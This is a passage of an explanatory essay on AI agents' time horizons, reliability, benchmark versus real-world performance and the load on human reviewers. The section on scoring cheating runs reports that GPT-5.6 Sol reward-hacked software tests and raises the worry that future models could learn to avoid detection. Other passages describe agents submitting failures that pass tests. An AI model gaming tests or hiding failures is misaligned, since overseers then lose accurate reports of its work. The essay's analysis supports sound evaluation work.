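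A supervisor might need a success rate above 80% because jobs often consist of several tasks that must all be done correctly. If an agent succeeds at each task 80% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes ten in a row 11% of the time. At 99% per task, it completes all ten 90% of the time.

Some benchmarks measure consistency by repeating each question. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on how often it got the other questions right. For someone who will ask only once and can't check the answer, the share of questions answered correctly every time is more informative than the average. But this is OpenAI's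 own result, and it can't be converted into a time horizon without data on how long the questions take humans.

### The gap on Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the required success rate can matter. Its TH1 horizons, 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, are 3.42 doublings apart. The slope follows from the formula used earlier:

β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

The odds at 99% are 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.595. The 99% horizon is therefore 4.595 / 0.405 ≈ 11.3 doublings below the 50% horizon:

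289 minutes / 2^11.3 ≈ 7 seconds

The same curve gives just under 7 minutes at 90% and just under 2 minutes at 95%.

Opus 4.5's success rate may not fall below 99% until tasks take somewhere between 15 seconds and 4 minutes, a range in which METR has few tasks. Taken literally, the 99% figure means that nobody should rely on the model for anything longer than choosing a file from a list. But METR's only tasks of that length are the single-step SWAA questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker model, had already answered practically all of those correctly.

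METR's curve fitting can also make the gap look too large. The fit heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that better results on short tasks can shorten a model's 50% horizon. When the analysis replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

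Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If a task listed at 10 minutes really takes an hour, a model that fails it looks unreliable on short tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. To estimate how such errors affect the horizons, METR added more random error to the times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error.

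For Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between them fell from about ten to six, the top of the range Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. METR is very unsure of the size of the correction, but much of the unusual gap could come from the method.

METR also compared different types of curve by fitting each one with one family of tasks left out and then predicting the results on that family. A version of METR's formula in which every model has the same slope made the best predictions. The slopes METR estimates for individual models, including the 0.4 for Opus 4.5, may therefore be largely noise. With a slope of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, although a new fit would probably change the 50%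 horizon too.

The date on which the 80% horizon passed one hour is just as fragile, because whether Opus 4.6 passed it depends on a small part of the task set. METR has published the descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1. Without those 34, the model's 80% horizon drops to about 51 minutes and its 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR considers the model's scores legitimate on the tasks that account for most of the drop at 50%.

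### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Here t is the task length and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the task length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

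The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p, which is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The horizon at 80% success is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, falling to 0.15 times at 90% and 0.015 times at 99%. The model fits the earlier description of a task that a single uncorrected error ruins, and it implies that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

Ord tested the ratio on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. He considered this close enough to a third, given the noise. The table below adds later models. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from TH1.1 and the rest from TH1.

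| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 56 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | about 1 h 10 min |

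Ord's model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well, but its predictions are too long for every AI model in the table, and more than three times too long for the last two. METR reads the 80% horizons from its own fitted curve, so the table compares two curves and doesn't test Ord's model directly against the recorded successes. When Ord drew his curve over the success rates of six agents, it fitted some better than METR's curve did and others worse.

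The dates when the 50% and 80% horizons reached one hour also count against a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant and horizons doubled every 131 days, the 80% horizon would reach an hour about seven months after the 50% horizon. In METR's data, it took about a year.

### Why 99% horizons remain unknown

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to describe how the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

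p = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord assumed. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He had expected Opus 4.5 to have a value of k close to the human one, which would have explained the large gap between its 50 and 80 percent horizons. But Hamilton's value was similar to those for other agents, which puzzled Ord. He thought noise in a single model's results might explain the mismatch. METR later found that its fit exaggerates such gaps, which may also explain it.

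A falling failure rate could mean that agents notice and repair their mistakes, but Ord's original paper pointed out that it could also arise without any repair. Suppose half the tasks in a set are easy for an agent, half are hard, and the agent has a constant failure rate on each kind. Most attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so the attempts still going later are mostly at the easy ones. The average failure rate then falls even though the rate on each kind of task stays the same. GPT-5's results near its horizon showed that tasks of the same length do differ this much in difficulty. Hamilton's result is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor can relax once an agent is well into a task.

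The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The next table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | METR's formula, slope 0.6 | Ord's constant rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 12 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| 90% horizon | 5 min | 9 min | 3 min |
| 99% horizon | 18 s | 52 s | 3 s |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 23% | 6% | 20% |

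We can't tell from the available results which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's formula for another seven. He estimates that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, compared with METR's 228. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible before seeing the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Supervisors therefore have no reliable estimate of how long a task can be before an agent fails one time in a hundred.

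A fixed success rate can also be an unfair standard, because people fail more often on long tasks too. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR probably understates progress towards human performance by requiring the same success rate at every length. The post acknowledges that this comparison needs better human data. Using a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date at which models reach human level from early to late 2026. Comparing models with people helps a supervisor decide who should do a task, but it doesn't reduce the damage from an unnoticed error.

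### Failures that show and failures that pass

The spreadsheet correction from the beginning can fail in two very different ways. The agent might stop with an error message and leave the dates unchanged. Or it might correct the dates and pass the new test, but silently break the monthly summary that relied on the old behaviour.

Whether failures are visible determines how much work an 80% success rate leaves for the person in charge. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and fails at two. If both failures stop with an error, she can see which tasks to redo. If both look finished, she has to examine all ten closely or accept two faulty results without knowing which they are.

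A time horizon counts both kinds of failure the same way. METR's scoring program has tests that the agent can't see, so it can reject a faulty result that looks complete. A company using an agent on new work usually has no such program. Some faulty results also pass METR's tests and count as successes, as maintainers have found when reviewing the code.

Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, which gives some idea of how failures have changed. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, which anyone watching would notice. o1 did this only twice. In 16 of its failures, o1 abandoned the task and submitted either a nonsensical answer or an unchecked solution. A nonsensical answer is easy to spot, but an unchecked solution may look finished. The study counts both together, so the counts don't show whether hidden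 failures became more common. o1's failures also came from harder tasks, which makes the two models harder to compare.

In one of their examples, GPT-4o made an ordinary mistake that is easy to miss. Asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, it wrote a program that considered only buildings completed that year. Such a program can run without an error and return a real building with a plausible height, so someone has to read the code or already know the answer to notice the mistake.

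Finding these mistakes is easier for people who know the work. In the team's small experiment with problems from METR's own code, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge an agent's solution, while contractors took 8. The maintainers' scores also correlated more strongly with one another (88% to 91%) than the contractors' scores did (50% to 60%). A reviewer who doesn't know the code may therefore spend longer on a solution and still misjudge it.

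If a maintainer needs 3.5 minutes to check each solution and the agent succeeds half the time, she spends about 7 minutes checking for each solution she can accept. At a success rate of 10%, she spends 35 minutes, which is longer than many small repairs would take her. These figures assume that she recognises every bad solution. Obvious failures take much less time to check, so two agents with the same success rate can require very different amounts of supervision.

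### Scoring a run in which the model cheated

Reward hacking makes the success rate itself harder to determine, because a passing score no longer shows whether the model could have done the task properly. METR has to decide how to count runs that involve reward hacking.

In June 2026, this decision determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways. The second column of the table applies each one to an invented task with eight runs: three honest successes, three honest failures and two runs that involve cheating.

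| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on the invented task | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 38% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 63% | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This gives the model no credit for a task it didn't do, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate the model's ability. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the others. It also left METR with no data for several long tasks that were especially informative about the horizon.

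The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The choice of scoring method also changes the ranking of models. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, GPT-5.6 Sol falls below Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours under one method and far above it under another. There are so few tasks of that length that rescoring a handful of runs can move the estimate this far.

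METR considers none of the three figures robust, but it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal, independent oversight.

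Even with this uncertainty, the intervals show that leading models had passed one hour at 50% success, since the lowest limit in any of them is 5 hours. The uncertainty matters more for deciding what to delegate. For that purpose, a cheating run is a failure, and often a hidden one, because the result passes the test even though the model hasn't done the work. Someone assessing how dangerous a model could be has reason to look at the higher estimates too, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly.

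Even the standard method depends on METR catching the cheating, because a run in which reviewers miss it counts as a success and lengthens the horizon. The amount of cheating can also change with the scaffold's prompts and the task's wording, so another evaluator might get a different result from the same model. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR might become more worried if future models show much less of this behaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

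## Do benchmark results carry over to real software work?

Automated scoring can mislead even when the agent hasn't cheated, because a project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test. In most comparisons so far, models have done worse on real work than on benchmarks. The size of the gap and whether it is growing are much less certain.

### What the tests leave out

In a benchmark, correcting the dates in the order spreadsheet involves one agent, one set of files and a program that checks the result. In a real company, the accountant and the sales manager may disagree about which date to use for an order placed at midnight. A colleague may be changing the same file, and running the full set of tests may occupy a server that someone else needs. An incorrect fix may put wrong dates in a tax return before anyone notices.

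METR's tasks contain very little of this, as METR acknowledges in the list of differences that Witkin quotes.

Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for messiness. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, although their success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. The growth rate might therefore carry over to real work even if the horizons themselves do not, but the team had no very messy tasks to test this on.

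In the failed runs the team read, agents struggled when the task gave them no feedback on whether they were on the right track, and when they had to find information they hadn't been given. Both situations are common in real projects.

In one of two further comparisons with more realistic work, Kwa and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a selection of problems from large public projects such as Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The horizon doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The team suspects that this difference comes from the human time estimates rather than from faster progress on more realistic problems. The people who labelled the problems estimated how long a maintainer would need, which may understate a contractor's time more on easy problems than on hard ones. That would make the earlier models' horizons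 look too short and the growth look too fast.

The other comparison used the problems from METR's own code on which contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. A time horizon therefore seems to carry over to real problems reasonably well if it is read as the time a newcomer to the code would need. The comparison covers only a few problems, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out much slower progress on the full range of software engineering work.

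### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

A contribution to a software project takes effect only when a maintainer merges it into the project's official code. METR has compared this standard with automatic scoring in two studies.

In the first, published in August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed the code by hand and concluded that none of it was ready to merge. Even the passing solutions had faults such as too few new tests, missing documentation or formatting that broke the project's rules. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring a passing solution up to standard, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

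An agent like this can still save time, but only if its failures are easy to recognise. Suppose a task takes a developer 75 minutes on her own, or 25 minutes if the agent gives her a passing solution to finish. If the agent succeeds 38% of the time, it saves her time on average only if she can recognise a failed attempt in less than about half an hour.

In the second, much larger study, from March 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by AI agents. They decided whether they would merge each solution or ask for changes, and gave their main reason, such as poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program or failure to solve the original problem.

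Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. On average, the agents' adjusted acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their automatic scores.

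METR found some evidence that acceptance rates rose more slowly than automatic scores, widening the gap between them, but it considers this result less certain.

The agents had only one attempt at each problem. A human contributor whose code isn't good enough usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again, and an agent could do the same. The study therefore shows that passing the tests isn't enough for acceptance, but not how many solutions would still be unacceptable after a round of comments.

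These results don't provide a simple correction to the time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, even an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable code only half the time. It would have no 80% horizon by the maintainers' standard, however long its benchmark horizon was. The share that maintainers reject probably varies with task length, but nobody has measured this well enough to draw a new curve of success by their standard.

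### The trial with experienced developers

The mergeability studies judge work that an agent completed alone. METR has also measured whether people work faster when they use AI as a tool. The summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports both that AI slowed experienced developers by 19% in early 2025 and that time horizons grew exponentially over six years.

METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 tasks their projects needed. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, so the tasks done with AI should have been no harder on average than the others. When they could use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

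Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterward, they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR found that the jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. People's impressions are therefore poor evidence of how much time AI saves them, even when they have just finished the work.

At the time of the trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. The slowdown is consistent with this, because the hour measures how long the tasks take someone new to the code, while the developers in the trial knew their projects well. METR thought the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions all contributed to the slowdown.

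The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed a great deal. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. In February 2026, it estimated that the returning developers had taken about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that the new recruits had taken 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Since both intervals extend to 9% more time, the results don't rule out a small slowdown in either group.

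METR did not trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial underestimated how much time AI saves. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but it could not say how much more, and it decided to redesign the experiment.

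### Success rates inside OpenAI

The everyday work that employees give to agents is the most direct evidence of how agents perform outside a test, but also the hardest to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimated success rates for research tasks that its staff gave to coding agents. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

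OpenAI estimates both how many hours of human work a task would require and whether the agent completed it on its own. METR uses timed human attempts for most of its tasks. It also gives every agent the same tasks, while OpenAI's tasks are whatever its staff needed that month.

An earlier report in September describes this work. OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to sort the agents' activity into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Agents did more in every phase than they had in January, but they rarely did high-level planning. They were used most, by far, to write code for research and infrastructure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

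An agent that needs one correction halfway through a task does not meet the standard of completing it without help, even if it has saved a researcher most of a day. In the September data, people had to intervene in more than half of the jobs of four to eight hours. Some of those jobs may still have ended well, so the success rates may understate how often agents were useful.

The rates also differ widely by kind of work. OpenAI gives three examples, and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two more from the same data. The report also cites OpenAI's warning that the results depend on more than model quality, because staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

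| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models for users | 25% |

In broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks between August and October, according to TechRadar. The average success rate for all tasks of a given length therefore doesn't reliably predict success on a particular task. An agent is likely to succeed about three times as often at watching a training run as at writing software for running models.

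These differences also mean that the choice of tasks could change the overall success rate considerably. Suppose staff give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and software for running models, and the success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If its share doubles to two-fifths, the overall rate rises to 47%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind of work.

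The overall success rate could also understate how much agents have improved, because people may hand over harder problems as they come to trust them. Giving each month's agents the same set of old tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks. The comparison would be more informative if the tasks came from the company's real work.

Staff value the agents despite the failures. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The median researcher's use of agents in October cost $2,400 a day at list prices. This is evidence that the agents are useful to people who choose the tasks and check the results. But like the impressions of the developers in METR's trial, it doesn't measure how much time the agents save.

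### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* converts the companies' data into time horizons and compares them with METR's chart. By his estimate, agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon. That chart resembles OpenAI's but covers a single period, so it can't show how fast Google's agents are improving.

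Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one in the company's own data to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, since failures for these reasons don't show that an agent lacks ability. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the difference between OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's nine doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check with METR's formula. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, is about 2.8 hours. The middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is about 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling higher. The slope is therefore the difference between the logarithms of the odds in the two bands. For October:

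ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16

ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62

β = 0.62 − 0.16 = 0.46

The logarithm of the odds at 80% is again 1.386, so the 80% horizon is (1.386 + 0.16) / 0.46 ≈ 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 16 minutes. The table gives the results for both months.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
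| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October result matches Naam's figure, but the match is partly luck. The calculation extends a line through two points to tasks more than ten times shorter than those it started from. The 80% horizon would be 34 minutes if the true rates were 48% and 33%, but under four minutes if they were 44% and 37%. OpenAI's two published rates support Naam's claim that the 80% horizon is well below an hour, but they can't confirm the exact figure.

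By this calculation, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research work passed one hour between March and October 2026, more than a year after models passed it on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon was still far below one hour.

#### How much of the gap comes from knowing the code

Naam also compares his figures with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. This implies benchmark horizons of almost nine hours for OpenAI's agents and about six hours for Google's.

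Much of that gap could arise because METR uses newcomers' times, while an OpenAI researcher may have written the code the agent is working on. Naam acknowledges this and estimates that newcomers take up to ten times as long as people who know the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the code, a tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about three.

Kwa and colleagues measured ratios from 5 to 18, which give a wider range. At those ratios, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take a contractor between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The benchmark would then overstate the horizon for OpenAI's work by a factor of about two to seven. That is between one and three doublings, or roughly four to eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months. These ratios come from one small experiment on METR's own code, and OpenAI's code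 may be easier or harder for a newcomer to learn.

If OpenAI's estimates refer instead to a capable newcomer, familiarity with the code explains none of the gap. The benchmark horizons in the comparison are also uncertain because they are estimated from the index rather than measured. METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 11 to 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Familiarity with the code could explain a gap of that size by itself. However, Mythos Preview is another company's model from early 2026, and OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger.

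#### Whether the gap is growing

Naam argues that the gap is growing, and a constant difference between experts and newcomers can't explain a growing gap. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* forecast implied.

Four months is a short period for such a conclusion. At the pace of recent years, the horizon would have doubled about once in that time, so the evidence for a growing gap is at most one missing doubling. OpenAI also changed its method between the September and November reports, so a difference between their results could reflect the new method rather than a change in the agents.

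The rough calculation from OpenAI's rates gives mixed results. From March to October, the 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter, which fits Naam's argument. But the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold over the same seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slightly slower than METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

The two horizons could separate because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. This also seemed to happen on METR's own tasks in 2025, but METR's fitting method exaggerated the difference. A curve through only two points is even less reliable. The curve could also flatten if staff changed which tasks they handed over, for example by giving agents more long but routine jobs such as monitoring.

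For someone planning to delegate work, the companies' data are still a better guide than a benchmark horizon because they describe the kind of work people actually delegate. At OpenAI, agents failed to finish without help on more than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. That result doesn't depend on converting the data into a time horizon.

### Work that depends on judgment

OpenAI's agents were least reliable at some kinds of programming, but researchers there also doubted the agents' judgment. Staff considered people better at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They also credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some staff who worked on the early stage of training had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

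METR tested this kind of work directly in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues present the update as evidence about abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, where much of the work is deciding what to measure. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that models fell short at both designing tests and scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing a test is difficult in a way that most of METR's earlier tasks are not. Besides working as a program, the test has to measure something that matters, be hard enough for the next generation of models and leave no shortcut to a passing score. The designer may discover only after weeks of use that it fails on one of these points, whereas in METR's earlier tasks the agent can often run its code and see whether it works.

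The finding that no AI-designed test was useful seems to conflict with METR's rating of some newer designs as "borderline above the bar", unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one METR would want to use. The models' proposals have improved, but an organisation that needs a new test would still have to rework a proposal or design the test itself.

The judges in this task were METR's own staff, who design tests for a living and have strong views about what makes a good one, so another organisation might have accepted some of the designs. Their standard is still a reasonable one for deciding whether models could replace them, since the models would have to do their work. With scores like these, a change in the judges' expectations from one year to the next can also look like a change in the models.

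The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones. He thinks researchers need to do much more work to understand what models can do in such cases. OpenAI similarly found that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on easily checked ones.

Progress on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to how fast judgment improves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark, so it could easily have missed a change.

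Mother Jones notes that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic also rests on well-specified tests, so the same caution applies. Scores on such tests could improve twice as fast without models becoming twice as good at deciding what to build. Any improvement in those decisions will also take longer to detect, because people have to judge the results and may disagree.

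## What hour-long tasks mean for human review

The most direct way to supervise an agent is for a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way by default. Longer tasks make this harder, first because there are more actions to approve. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test in which agents operate a computer, agents averaged 301 to 450 steps on 19% of the tasks that people considered easy and 43% of those they considered hard. At ten seconds per approval, 300 steps would take a person 50 minutes, nearly as long as doing an hour-long task herself.

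People are involved in a smaller share of agents' actions as tasks get more complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones.

If nobody approves the steps, an early mistake has time to spread. Suppose the agent correcting the order spreadsheet wrongly decides, in its first minute, that an order belongs to the day the warehouse packed it. It then rewrites the monthly summary and the tests to match. By the time a person reviews the work, all the parts are consistent and the tests pass, so the reviewer has to work back through everything to find the wrong assumption.

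Step-by-step approval can fail even when someone reviews every step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model for very long tasks. The model's actions could each look acceptable and still lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

These are good reasons to expect trouble from longer tasks, but they depend on equating the length of a task with the time between checks, which can differ. The amount of review also depends on how fast the agents work, how many are running and how long their work takes to check. The damage from a missed mistake depends on how soon the mistake becomes irreversible.

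### How much work builds up between two checks

A review window is the time between two points at which a person inspects an agent's work and can stop or undo it. How much an agent does in that time depends on how fast it works. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) timed people and agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time, so an hour of human work took them about seven minutes.

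Suppose one agent works at that speed without a break, and a person reviews its work once an hour. Each hour, the agent completes work that would take a human about eight and a half hours. If checking the work takes a quarter as long as doing it, the reviewer needs about 2.1 hours to check each hour of the agent's output, so she falls further behind throughout the day.

The general formula is:

R = n × s × c

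R is the hours of review needed for each hour that passes, and n is the number of agents. The speed, s, is the number of hours a person would need to do what one agent does in an hour, and c is the time needed to check the work as a share of the time a person would need to do it. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Human hours of work per hour | Review needed per hour |
|---|---|---|
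| One agent, checking takes a quarter of the working time | 8.5 | 2.1 hours |
| Four agents | 34 | 8.5 hours |
| Sixteen agents | 137 | 34 hours |
| Checking takes half the working time | 8.5 | 4.3 hours |
| Checking takes a tenth of the working time | 8.5 | 51 minutes |
| The agent runs for only 15 minutes in each hour | 2.1 | 32 minutes |
| The agent takes 2.2 times as long as a person | 0.45 | 7 minutes |

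The formula doesn't include task length, so one eight-hour task creates as much review as eight one-hour tasks if the agent's speed and the share of time needed for checking stay the same. At the speed in the example, an agent finishes a one-hour task in seven minutes and a 40-hour task in under five hours. Someone who looks once an hour will find eight of the short tasks already finished, but will have four chances to stop the long one before it ends.

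Longer tasks add to the burden of review if each hour of work takes longer to check, which seems likely when a reviewer has to reconstruct a long chain of decisions. But eight shorter, unrelated tasks may require her to learn eight unfamiliar pieces of code.

The time between checks matters more directly when later work builds on earlier work. If checks are hourly and a mistake is equally likely at any moment, the agent does on average 4.3 human hours of work after the mistake before the next check. Checking every 15 minutes reduces that to about one human hour.

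#### How certain the numbers are

The agent's speed varies most with the kind of work. The last row of the table comes from *ClawBench* (2026), which gave agents 153 everyday online tasks. The median run took 593 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 266 seconds for people. A person could easily keep up with one agent on these tasks, but would often be faster doing them herself.

The seven-minute figure also covers only successful attempts, and unsuccessful ones can take longer. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope and similar biological images, the runs with the worst scores took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for those with good scores. But among runs on the same task, running time had almost no relation to the score, which suggests that the slow runs came mainly from harder tasks and that a long run is not in itself a warning sign.

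The checking time is an assumption, and few studies have measured anything close to it. METR's estimate of about a third for bringing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passing solutions up to standard includes repairs as well as checking. Google's figures suggest a much lower share for code written by people.

### What people manage in code review

In a code review, a developer other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the program. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016, well before coding agents existed.

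Google's code reviews are quick because the changes are small. The median change affected 24 lines, and usually one person reviewed it. Developers waited a median of less than an hour for a first response to small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The whole process took a median of under four hours, compared with 15 to 24 hours in the studies of other companies that Sadowski and colleagues cite. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) also found that smaller changes seem to get a faster first response.

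Speed is one reason to keep changes small. Another is that, according to earlier studies, reviewers make fewer useful comments as changes grow. Google strongly encouraged its developers to split up their work.

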